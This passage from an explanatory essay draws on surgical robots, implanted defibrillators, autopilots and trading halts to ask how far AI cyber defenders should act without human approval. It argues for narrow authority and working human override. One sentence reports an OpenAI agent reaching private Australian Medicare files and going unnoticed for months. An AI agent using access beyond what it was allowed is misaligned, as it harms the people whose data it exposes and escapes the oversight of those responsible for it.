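Most surgical robots have very little autonomy. The surgeon moves two handles at a console, and the robot's arms repeat the movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. The best-known of these robots, the da Vinci, was used in about 3.15 million operations worldwide in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of all American operations use robots, and a surgeon controls every movement. That share sounds too high for surgery as a whole. Yee and colleagues cite 24.2%, but only for minimally invasive abdominal operations on hospital inpatients between 2012 and 2019.

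Even a humanoid robot may have no autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes robots removing the gallbladders of two live pigs, with a senior surgeon steering them from a console throughout.

A few devices do act by themselves. A bone-cutting robot carries out a plan that a surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart without anyone approving the shock, even when the patient is asleep.

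### Levels of surgical autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy because medical robots had no scale like the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Follows the user's commands, perhaps on a smaller scale | Controls every movement |
| 1, assistance | Guides the tool, or keeps it out of forbidden areas | Stays in continuous control |
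| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Says where the stitches go, watches and intervenes if necessary |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Works out strategies and carries one out without close oversight | Chooses or approves the strategy |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions, like a trainee surgeon | Supervises as a qualified doctor |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

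The largest change comes between Levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon stops steering the machine and can only start, stop or correct it. In 2017, Yang and colleagues thought some devices had already reached Level 3, but they called a Level 5 robot surgeon science fiction.

Other writers apply the scale differently. Yang and colleagues put a robot that copies the surgeon's hands at Level 0, while *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts it at Level 1, the lowest level in its version. That paper rates a bone-milling robot at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* rates the same kind of machine at Level 4. A hospital therefore learns little from a level alone. It also needs to know what the robot could damage, since a robot that harvests hair follicles and one that mills a hip can share a level.

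### What American regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for surgical robots it cleared between 2015 and 2023. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 records. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher.

AquaBeam, a Level 2 device, removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a map drawn by the surgeon. Another Level 2 device is a hand-held bone tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. At Level 3, TSolution One mills bone for hip and knee implants, ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles, and iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide. *Surgery 4.0* also counts eye lasers and radiotherapy machines as highly autonomous, but the seven devices include neither, so part of the disagreement about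 levels is about what counts as a surgical robot.

Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Two makers had told the FDA about machine-learning features. Three others advertised such features on their websites, but the FDA's summaries of their devices did not mention them.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still uses this count and identifies no Level 4 or Level 5 robot in clinical use. The FDA has cleared more devices since 2023, so the totals are out of date, but there is no sign that the highest level of autonomy has risen.

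### How a robot cuts bone or aims radiation

A bone-milling robot follows a plan based on a CT scan. Software proposes the shape of the implant cavity, and the surgeon adjusts and approves the plan.

The next step, called registration, is to locate the scanned bone on the operating table. The surgeon typically touches a set of points on the exposed bone with a probe, and the software calculates the shift and rotation that best match these points to the scan. The effect of a rotation error grows with distance from the centre of rotation. A one-degree error puts a cut 100 millimetres from the centre 1.7 millimetres out of place, so the surgeon checks the match at landmarks on the bone before cutting starts.

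During the cut, clamps or markers show whether the bone has moved. If it moves too far, the robot stops and the surgeon registers the bone again. The software keeps the cutter inside the approved volume, and the surgeon watches the tool with a stop button within reach.

Robotic radiotherapy works in much the same way. Doctors approve a plan that sets the dose and beam directions, and X-ray images then show where the patient's skull or spine is. The machine corrects for small shifts and switches off the beam after a large one. A lung tumour moves with every breath, so the software predicts its position from chest movement and checks the prediction against new images.

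These machines can follow a plan made the day before because bone keeps its shape. But a robot can carry out a plan accurately and still harm the patient if the plan leaves something out. In a German trial that Honl and colleagues published in 2003, surgeons attempted 74 hip replacements with an early milling robot and did 80 by hand. The robot positioned the implants more accurately, but 11 of the 61 hips it completed later dislocated, compared with 3 of the 80 done by hand. The researchers pointed to muscle damage during the robotic operations, which followed plans that described only bone.

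The automatic stop must also work when the controlling software is wrong. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Earlier models had separate hardware that blocked the beam if the settings were dangerous, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

### Robots that stitch and cut soft tissue

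Soft tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so a surgical robot has to keep adjusting its plan. In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) rejoined cut bowel in four live pigs. The software generated several stitching plans, a person chose one, and the robot sewed. Its stitches were more evenly spaced and more consistent in size than expert surgeons', according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

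*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that the surgical robot STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals. STAR required specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled setting, according to The Robot Report.

Krieger's group then trained two neural networks to do part of a gallbladder removal (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*). The first network takes the camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns the instruction and the images into movements. When the first network detects a mistake, it replaces the normal instruction with a correction.

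To produce the training data, people steered the robot through about 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. They started some from a bad position, such as after a missed grasp, so that the software could learn to recover. In the 17-step procedure, the robot grasps the gallbladder, then puts three clips on each of two tubes and cuts each tube between the clips, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut.

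The robot completed all 17 steps without human correction on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It made mistakes but recovered from them. In one video on the project's *SRT-H* web page, it is about to clip both tubes together when the first network redirects it to just one of them.

People still did much of the work. Before the training recordings, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026, *ImitateCholec*) separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue, which is a large part of the difficulty in a real operation. They also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A third robotic arm held each organ still. In the tests, the robot could signal that it needed a different instrument, but a person had to fit it.

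In September 2026 Yee and colleagues reported a learned system that operated on live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable attempts at removing the appendix, or rehearsing the removal, in four live rabbits. Two general-purpose robot arms, controlled by a policy trained on these recordings, then operated on four other rabbits and completed the operation in three.

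The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase from video failed with the camera used in the live operations. The robot could apply the electric current that cuts tissue only if five conditions held: the policy's signal to apply it exceeded a threshold, the signal occurred twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's safety switch permitted it.

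Two of their findings are relevant to how such machines should be tested. Of the 31 designs they compared in simulation, those that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to control the instruments less safely. Training the policy on dead rabbits first did not change any decision in the live rabbits.

### What a few successful operations leave open

Eight successes out of eight are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of such a run. For three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, so a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it is no worse.

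The 136 successful steps are not much stronger evidence than the eight operations, because steps on the same organ are not independent. Small error rates also add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 84% of the time.

If Kim and colleagues chose the eight test organs in the same way as the training organs, their result does not cover the one gallbladder in ten with unusual anatomy, where a robot is more likely to cut the wrong tube. ZME Science notes that removed organs do not bleed or breathe, that the camera lens does not fog up, and that the cameras on the robot's wrists were too large for keyhole surgery. Tests on removed organs also cannot show how a patient recovers, and a bowel join with perfectly even stitches can still leak several days later.

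### How the FDA judges a device, and one that will change

The FDA asks for more evidence as a device's risk increases. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker shows, through a route called 510(k), that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If there is no such product, a moderate-risk device can go through the De Novo route, and makers of later products can then use it as their comparison. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found, 44 came through 510(k) and five through De Novo.

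Yang and colleagues cite a survey that put the average cost of bringing a device to market at $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. In the survey, 510(k) took 10 months from the first filing and premarket approval took 54 months from the first conversation with the FDA, so the two times are not directly comparable.

The cheaper route has a known weakness that Lee and colleagues call "predicate creep". Each new robot may differ only slightly from the last, but after many steps the newest may have little in common with the one regulators first examined. Lee and colleagues also point out that surgeons control the risk of current Level 2 and Level 3 robots by reviewing what the machine proposes. That safeguard does not work for a robot that makes its own medical decisions. Such a robot would also be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate, so Yang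 and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the design while medical bodies license the robot as they license surgeons.

Learning systems also pose a problem because their makers will want to retrain them after clearance. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

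Suppose the maker of a bone robot wants to retrain the software that outlines bones on CT scans. The plan might allow new training scans from certain hospitals and require a test on 500 scans that the software has never processed. The maker could release the new version only if its outlines were at least as accurate as before, both on average and for older patients and those with metal implants. If the maker wanted the software to decide how much bone to remove, the maker would have to submit a new application, because the plan does not cover that change.

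When a later product uses the 510(k) route, the FDA compares it with the version it originally authorised, without the changes made under the plan. This limits predicate creep. But the FDA approves the test in advance and does not review each result before the new version reaches patients. If the 500 scans lack some rare deformity, every retrained version can pass and still handle that deformity badly.

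### What adverse-event reports can tell

After clearance, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) examined 10,624 such reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

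These reports are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody predicted, such as sparks from an instrument or a broken piece that falls into the patient. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because many events go unreported, the database does not record how many operations went well, and a burst of reports may follow a lawsuit or a news story. A report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it, since the patient may have died from the disease or from a surgeon's mistake. Because surgeons steered nearly all of these robots, the reports contain little about machines that act by themselves.

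### When a surgeon can take over

A surgeon can usually take over safely from a bone-milling robot, because the bone stays as it is when the robot stops and the surgeon can finish the cavity with hand tools. In the German trial, the system failed in 13 of the 74 attempts, and the surgeons were able to complete those operations by hand because they had long experience of the manual method. Yang and colleagues expect basic surgical skills to decline as robots do more of the work, which would leave surgeons less able to take over just as the robots' tasks became harder.

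In soft-tissue surgery, the danger of stopping a robot depends on when it stops. If a gallbladder robot stops after placing its clips but before cutting, the surgeon has time to decide what to do. If it stops with its jaws around a bleeding artery, opening them may restart the bleeding, and pulling the instrument away may tear the vessel. A stop command that always freezes the robot, or always makes it let go, will therefore be wrong in some situations. Designers have to choose a safe response for each step, and the surgeon has to know what the robot will do.

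With some machines, a human can stop the treatment but cannot finish it by hand. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the laser then reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. No surgeon could aim those pulses manually. Stopping halfway leaves the cornea unevenly shaped until the laser can resume, so a needless stop does some harm, but stopping is still right if the eye moves out of range. A radiotherapy machine needs an exact record of the dose already given, because staff cannot safely complete an interrupted treatment without it.

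### The implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator works without supervision. Doctors place it under the skin of people at risk of sudden cardiac death. It measures the heart's rhythm continuously, and if the lower chambers beat dangerously fast, it sends either small pacing pulses or a strong shock to restore the rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes without treatment, so there is no time to ask a doctor and the patient cannot answer.

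The doctor grants the authority beforehand by programming a heart-rate limit and a delay. The device acts only if the heart rate stays above the limit for the whole delay. Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023) say in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* that doctors now often set the device to wait for 30 fast beats, so most treatments start within ten seconds. At 200 beats a minute, 30 beats take nine seconds.

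An implanted defibrillator can be wrong in two ways. It gives inappropriate therapy when it mistakes another rhythm, such as a harmless burst from the heart's upper chambers, for a dangerous one. It gives unnecessary therapy when the dangerous rhythm is real but would have stopped by itself, as about 35% of ventricular tachycardia episodes do. Noordman and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a third of treatments save a life. Shocks are painful and frightening, and treatment can occasionally set off a worse rhythm.

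### The MADIT-RIT trial

For years doctors had programmed implanted defibrillators to act early, because they reasoned that a missed arrhythmia could kill and a needless shock usually would not. The MADIT-RIT trial (2012) tested whether that was the right balance, and a cyber defender's threshold for acting could be tested in a similar way. The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients, none of whom had yet had a life-threatening arrhythmia, to one of three settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) summarises the settings. The results cover an average of 1.4 years of follow-up.

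| Setting | Patients | At 170–199 beats a minute | At 200 or more | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | Acts after 2.5 seconds | Acts after 1 second | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High rate | 500 | Does not act | Acts after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | Acts after 60 seconds | Acts after 12 seconds, or 2.5 seconds from 250 beats | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

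The high-rate and delayed settings both cut inappropriate therapy by about three-quarters or more. The share of patients treated for real arrhythmias also fell, from 22% to 9% with the high-rate setting and 6% with the delayed one, but patients did not faint significantly more often. Many of the arrhythmias that devices had been treating must have ended harmlessly without treatment.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The high-rate setting was associated with a 55% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%). The delayed setting was associated with a 44% lower risk, but the confidence interval for that reduction included zero. Only 71 patients died, so a few more or fewer deaths in one group would have changed the result noticeably. The American College of Cardiology called the findings hypothesis-generating and suggested that the pacing pulses, which doctors had thought gentle,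 might do harm.

Researchers have not established why fewer patients died. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* found no significant link between inappropriate shocks and death, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. It did find higher mortality after inappropriate pacing among patients with one type of heart disease. Sicker patients may have more episodes that the device misclassifies, so this finding doesn't prove that the pacing caused any deaths.

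The evidence for fewer needless treatments is much more consistent. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in an earlier study, PREPARE, the share of patients who received shocks in the first year fell from 17% to 9%. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a later randomised trial, ADVANCE III, in which devices that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 gave fewer inappropriate shocks than those that waited for 18 out of 24, without more fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting, though the registry had no comparison group.

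Older devices do not get better settings automatically. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that defibrillators implanted before these trials most likely still use earlier settings unless someone has changed them. When one centre reprogrammed its patients' devices, they received less inappropriate therapy than an earlier group, while fainting and deaths were similar.

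Some devices let the patient refuse treatment. A wearable defibrillator sounds an alarm before a shock, and a conscious patient can cancel it by pressing two buttons together. Noordman and colleagues propose a similar option for implanted devices. A phone or watch would warn the patient, and the treatment would go ahead unless the patient pressed a button, so an unconscious patient would still get the shock. The warning would return every ten seconds during the first minute and less often after that, and above a certain heart rate the device would act regardless. The app is still hypothetical, and its inventors worry that an alarm could distract a driver, that a bystander could press the button, or that a criminal could hack the software and withhold a shock the patient needs.

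## Which lessons carry over to cyber defence

The inventors of the defibrillator app had to imagine a criminal who might interfere with it, but anyone who installs an automated defender can assume that such criminals exist. The table compares the three fields on this point and eight others that affect whether a machine can act without approval.

| Point | Aircraft | Surgical robots and implants | Automated defenders |
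|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Rare, and weather doesn't adapt | Rare, and tissue doesn't adapt | Expected, and able to learn the defender's rules |
| Pace of change | Years between designs | Years between designs, though every patient differs | New software, accounts and attacks every day |
| Operating envelope | Written in numbers, such as visibility | One bone, one organ or a range of heart rates | Clear for one type of laptop, vague for a whole network |
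| Safe fallback | Climb away and land elsewhere | Stop milling the bone; none once the heart fibrillates | Disconnect the laptop; often none for a hospital or factory |
| Time for a person to take over | Minutes at altitude, a second or two near the ground | Ample with bone, seconds with a bleeding artery | From seconds to days |
| Common-cause failure | A fault can affect a whole fleet, but regulators can restrict it | Usually one patient at a time, though implants share software | One update can reach every customer within minutes |
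| Reversibility | Pilots can abandon a landing until late | Cuts are permanent | People can undo most commands, but not all the consequences |
| Investigation and reporting | Independent investigators and duties to report | Makers must report harm | A few new bodies and mostly voluntary sharing |
| Certifier who can refuse | Yes | Yes | None for the quality of the defender's decisions |

The last column covers very different cases. An office laptop does about as well as a bone-milling robot on most rows, while a hospital's whole network does worse than either autopilots or surgical robots on nearly every row.

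### An opponent on a changing network

An autopilot meets dangerous winds by chance, but an attacker looks for the rare conditions in which a system fails. Aviation's failure rates are therefore a poor model for cyber defence. Its rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is a better model, because the rule applies however unlikely the failure is.

An opponent also makes ordinary faults harder to recognise. Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025 after a change in database permissions doubled the size of a file for its bot-detection system, and the traffic software could not handle a file that large. The company first suspected a flood of hostile traffic, according to Windows Report's *Cloudflare CEO Apologises After Major Outage; Says It Wasn’t a Cyberattack* (2025). An automated defender could make the same mistake and start blocking customers in response to its own fault.

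Networks also change faster than aircraft, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, told Congress that the rate of patching and upgrading is increasing, according to The Vanguard USA. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is much longer, but even that slower trend makes a defender's track record go out of date sooner than an autopilot's.

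An airline can define the conditions for automatic landing in fog with a few numbers and a list of runways. Nobody can do this for a company network where staff keep installing new software. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, quotes British military doctrine that favours automation where situations are "bounded and fast-moving". Ransomware moves fast on any network, but the situation is bounded only where the network's owner has made it so, for example with a group of identical laptops that can run only approved programs. An organisation can therefore let the same AI defender safely do more by standardising its computers and restricting what they can run.

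### Somewhere safe to stop, and time to get there

When the FAA stopped departures across the United States on 13 November 2026, about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. All of them landed safely, and some radio frequencies and radar channels kept working throughout, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). Stopping departures was an expensive fallback, because airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, but nobody was hurt.

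Many organisations have no such state for their networks, and building one creates its own risks. On the same day, Workday was testing its disaster recovery site when services there suddenly connected to the live databases. Workday, which runs personnel systems for about 11,500 organisations, shut customers out while it checked the data, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. A defender that switches operations to a backup site in an emergency could cause the same accident.

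The time available for a person to act varies more in cyber defence than in the other fields. In *The Autopilot Problem* (2023), Draeger, of the US Army Cyber Institute, applies the lessons of aviation accidents to computer security. She argues that outside combat few things are as urgent as people think, because "you can always make another pass." That is true of many intrusions. In one described by the security company Barracuda, an intruder with a former contractor's key took about 44 hours to compromise some ten cloud accounts (InfoCity, *Кибератаки и сбои ноября затронули мировых IT-гигантов*, 2026). The FBI warned the same month that an AI tool called ARTEX had in some cases given attackers privileged access in under three hours, which still leaves an analyst on shift time to respond. But when a program is encrypting fifty files a second, an analyst does not have time for another pass.

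### One fault, many customers

Draeger also describes two Alaska Airlines aircraft that scraped their tails on take-off within six minutes of each other in January 2023, after software had calculated their weights about 20,000 to 30,000 pounds too low. The airline's duty director then stopped its flights nationwide. He could do so after only two incidents because aircraft take off one after another. Surgeons likewise encounter a robot's fault one patient at a time. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, crashed computers around the world before anyone could explain the first crash.

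A vendor's deliberate response can affect as many customers as its mistakes can. In November 2026 ConnectWise, whose remote-control software IT support companies use, disabled five extensions in about 400 partner environments as a precaution. Having an extension installed did not prove an intrusion, according to International Business Times UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November*. The precaution may well have been right, but each partner could see the effect only on its own customers, so only ConnectWise could have measured the total effect.

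### What the autopilot proves

Pilots still supervise autopilots, although the systems' record has led to their use for new tasks, such as landing in fog. Supporters of autonomous defence sometimes argue instead that autopilots earned freedom from oversight by proving themselves over millions of flights. The technology chief of a company that develops autonomous flight writes in Fortune (2026) that "autonomy should not be viewed as a replacement for pilots". Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* reports that a demonstrator aircraft flew from gate to gate hands-free in 2023, so limited capability is not the only reason pilots remain. Surgical robots have not replaced surgeons either, and surgeons usually keep their hands on the controls.

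The machines allowed to act without human approval have narrow tasks, as with ground collision avoidance, Autoland and the implanted defibrillator. When they act, the person is unconscious or would be too slow, and doing nothing would probably be fatal. They are allowed to act at least as much because the person can't respond in time as because of the machine's record.

Airliner autopilots would support ending human supervision of AI cyber defence only if pilots had stopped supervising them because of their good record, and that hasn't happened. This doesn't prove that supervision is necessary, because pilots may have stayed for reasons other than safety, such as the law, trade unions and nervous passengers.

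*The Intent Architect* (AFCEA, 2026), a prize-winning essay by the technology journalist David Geer, develops the flying analogy furthest. Geer calls the twenty minutes an analyst may need to get approval an eternity, and proposes that commanders state their intent and let software act on it. He models this on VENOM, a US Air Force programme that is fitting F-16s with autonomous controls. But VENOM's software is supervised by a pilot in the aircraft, who can start or stop each algorithm during the flight, whereas Geer's software would isolate computers immediately, without supervision, and a person would review the results afterwards.

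His sample order also shows how hard it is to state an intent. It requires the defender to keep core services running 99.9% of the time and to instantly isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement across the network. In a 30-day month, 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime. If the suspicious machine is a core server that takes an hour to check, the defender cannot obey both parts.

Ong and colleagues draw on the experience of clinicians and aviation experts to reach the opposite lesson for medicine. They say automation made flying safer but sometimes led people to trust it too much, and that doctors should treat AI as a "digital copilot" and practise a minimum amount without it. Draeger similarly wants analysts to keep examining network traffic by hand. Such a partnership only works if the person contributes something. Computer Weekly points out that a disengaged analyst who approves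 decisions without context provides no meaningful oversight. A network whose analysts work that way loses little by letting software isolate a laptop without their approval.

### Why cyber defence could move faster

The strongest argument against this caution is that many network actions are easy to undo and repeat. A test landing needs an aircraft and a crew, and nobody can perform the same operation twice on one patient. A technician can isolate and reconnect a spare laptop every two minutes, or 720 times a day. Ten laptops would allow 36,000 trials in five days, more than the roughly 30,000 trials without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Mistakes in real use are affordable too, at the $200 assumed earlier for a laptop. An office has no reason to wait the 51 years that aviation took to get from Sperry's hands-off flight to an automatic landing with passengers.

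The reply is right for small actions, with some limits. Those 36,000 trials would show that the command works and that people can reverse it on that type of laptop, but testing whether the defender picks the right laptop takes varied cases from real work. An attacker could also provoke the defender a hundred times to learn its rules. With an hourly limit in place, an organisation could reasonably let the defender isolate laptops unsupervised after weeks of evidence, but that evidence wouldn't justify letting it act unsupervised on the payment server.

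### A ransomware rule based on ground collision avoidance

The F-16 system acts at the last moment when it can still save the aircraft, pulls up for a few seconds, then returns control to the pilot. A defender could respond to encryption on the manufacturer's file server in a similar way.

Let n be the number of files already encrypted, r the number encrypted each second, and m the seconds the defender needs to stop the program. B is the number of files that staff can restore without serious disruption. The defender acts when

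n + r × m ≥ B

Suppose, with invented figures, that the program encrypts 50 files a second, stopping it takes 10 seconds, and staff can easily restore 5,000 files. The defender then acts once the program has encrypted 4,500 files, 90 seconds after it starts at 02:40. If the defender waited twenty minutes for an analyst, the company would lose 60,000 files. The rule would not work at 600 files a second, because the program would encrypt 6,000 files while the defender was stopping it. The company would then need a faster command or better backups.

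Acting late helps the defender avoid interrupting normal work. The F-16's developers measured how long pilots waited before pulling up, and the manufacturer can similarly use shadow mode to measure how many files its ordinary programs rewrite. If the payroll run never rewrites more than 3,000 files, a rule with a higher limit won't interrupt it. A yearly job that compresses 300,000 old files would still trigger the rule, so the defender should also require a second sign of an attack, such as changes to decoy files that no legitimate program opens.

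The response should be as limited as the F-16's. The defender freezes the program and stops its account from writing to the server, but deletes nothing and leaves other users connected. An analyst can later run a copy of the frozen program in an isolated laboratory to see whether it encrypts files. If it does, that would be unusually good evidence that the defender prevented harm, comparable to the data from the jet's flight recorder.

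Handing back control is harder in cyber defence than in the F-16, because the danger to the aircraft has passed once it is climbing, but the intruder is still inside the network after the freeze. If the freeze expired after fifteen minutes, encryption would resume, so the freeze has to stay in place until a named person lifts it. If a second program starts encrypting before then, the count continues from where it stopped and the defender acts almost at once.

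The comparison with the F-16 system fails when the intruder knows the rule, because an intruder, unlike the ground, can deliberately stay just below the trigger. If the defender counts each account separately, he can encrypt 4,400 files from each of ten stolen accounts. He can also encrypt only the company's 4,400 most valuable drawings. Counting across the whole network and giving important files more weight would make both attacks harder, but ordinary work would then trigger the rule more often. The intruder might also use the payroll account to rewrite worthless files on payday so that the defender blocks the account, which is another reason to keep the response small. Or he could disable the defender first, or steal the data without encrypting anything. The rule is still worth having because it would limit the damage from a hurried intruder and slow down a well-informed one, but it is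 unlikely to match the F-16 system's record.

### Driverless cars and trading halts

Mohsin and colleagues based their scale for SOCs on the SAE levels for driving, where Levels 3 and 4 differ in who has to make things safe when the automation reaches its limits. At Level 3 the car alerts the driver to take over, while at Level 4 it must reach a safe condition itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. A Level 4 car also drives itself only where and when its designers specify. An AI defence system that runs overnight with no analyst on call must likewise be able to reach a safe condition itself, even if its individual actions are simple, because nobody is available to take over.

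Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, argues against unsupervised defence by asking why anyone would give an algorithm their whole defence if they would not put their family in a driverless car without a steering wheel or brake pedal. Zoox began carrying the public in such cars in Las Vegas in 2025, within a limited area. The comparison therefore supports not giving AI control of the whole defence, but it does not rule out giving it narrow authority, and Durbin himself accepts automated containment in the first seconds of an attack. His better argument is that an autonomous system uses its own output as the input to its next decision, so one piece of bad data can lead to a series of errors.

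American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 in the afternoon, whatever the reason, so that people have time to think. An organisation could similarly suspend the defender's authority after, say, twenty isolations in an hour, without first working out whether they were mistakes. One risk is that people react to a trigger they know about. When China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016, investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the scheme after it had closed the market early twice in four days.

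### Who investigates a cyber incident

The aviation industry learned about the dangers of confused handovers and reliance on single sensors because independent investigators published what had happened. The closest American equivalent in cyber security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up by the government in February 2022. It produced three reports, on the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In the third, the board accused Microsoft of avoidable errors, and the company's chief executive then told staff to put security above everything else.

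In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that a memo cited "eliminating the misuse of resources". MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the deputy secretary of homeland security said the following month that the board would return "at the right time". The order that created the board was still in force in September 2025, but the board had no members.

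In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025), who helped create the board and later served on it, sees a limit to the aviation model. Unlike an air accident, which has a clear end, an intrusion may still be under way when a review begins, and the review would then distract the people fighting it. The board also could not compel anyone to cooperate. Companies worried that CISA, the agency that helped them during attacks, would pass what they told it to the board, so Greene wants to separate the board from CISA.

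Australia appointed a similar board on 1 May 2026. It reviews incidents only after the response has ended, and it does not assign blame. The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* reports that the board can compel information from those who refuse to help, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had not yet used its own power to review major attacks. In early December, the board was still inviting experts to join its review panels, and the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *The Cyber Incident Review Board* listed no reviews. Governments created all three bodies to study attacks, so it is unclear whether any would investigate an outage that a defender caused by mistake.

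Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the American outages of November 2026, but said nobody could rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Erin Applebaum, a lawyer for airline passengers, said that letting an agency or company investigate itself is "a recipe for shortcuts", as Rice reports in *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages*.

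### Reporting, and the power to refuse

Investigators also need to hear about incidents. An OpenAI agent gained access to private Australian Medicare files in June 2026, but OpenAI did not detect this until August and told the government in September, HeadTopics reports. In November the government accepted a review's 18 recommendations, which include considering deadlines for reporting such incidents. The recommendations create no duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, much as American pilots can when they report their own unintentional errors.

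The United States relies on voluntary information sharing. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July 2026, does not make reporting mandatory, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Congress had extended legal protection for companies that share threat information only until 30 September 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Neither arrangement requires a vendor to disclose how often its AI defender isolates the wrong machine.

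No regulator approves automated defenders the way the FAA approves landing systems. The US order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require outside assessment of some security products from December 2027, but it mainly concerns whether the product is secure, so a defender could pass and still make poor decisions. For now, only the customer can refuse to use a defender. The customer would have to give that decision to someone who can read the test results and whose bonus does not depend on switching the defender on.

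## Human override that works at machine speed

A customer who switches on an automated defender usually assigns a person to supervise it and catch its mistakes. But that person may have only seconds to judge an action, may be out of practice, or may have lost the connection needed to stop the defender. An override is any way for a person to stop, reverse or forbid the defender's actions, and it needs as much testing as the defender does.

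### Why supervising a machine is difficult

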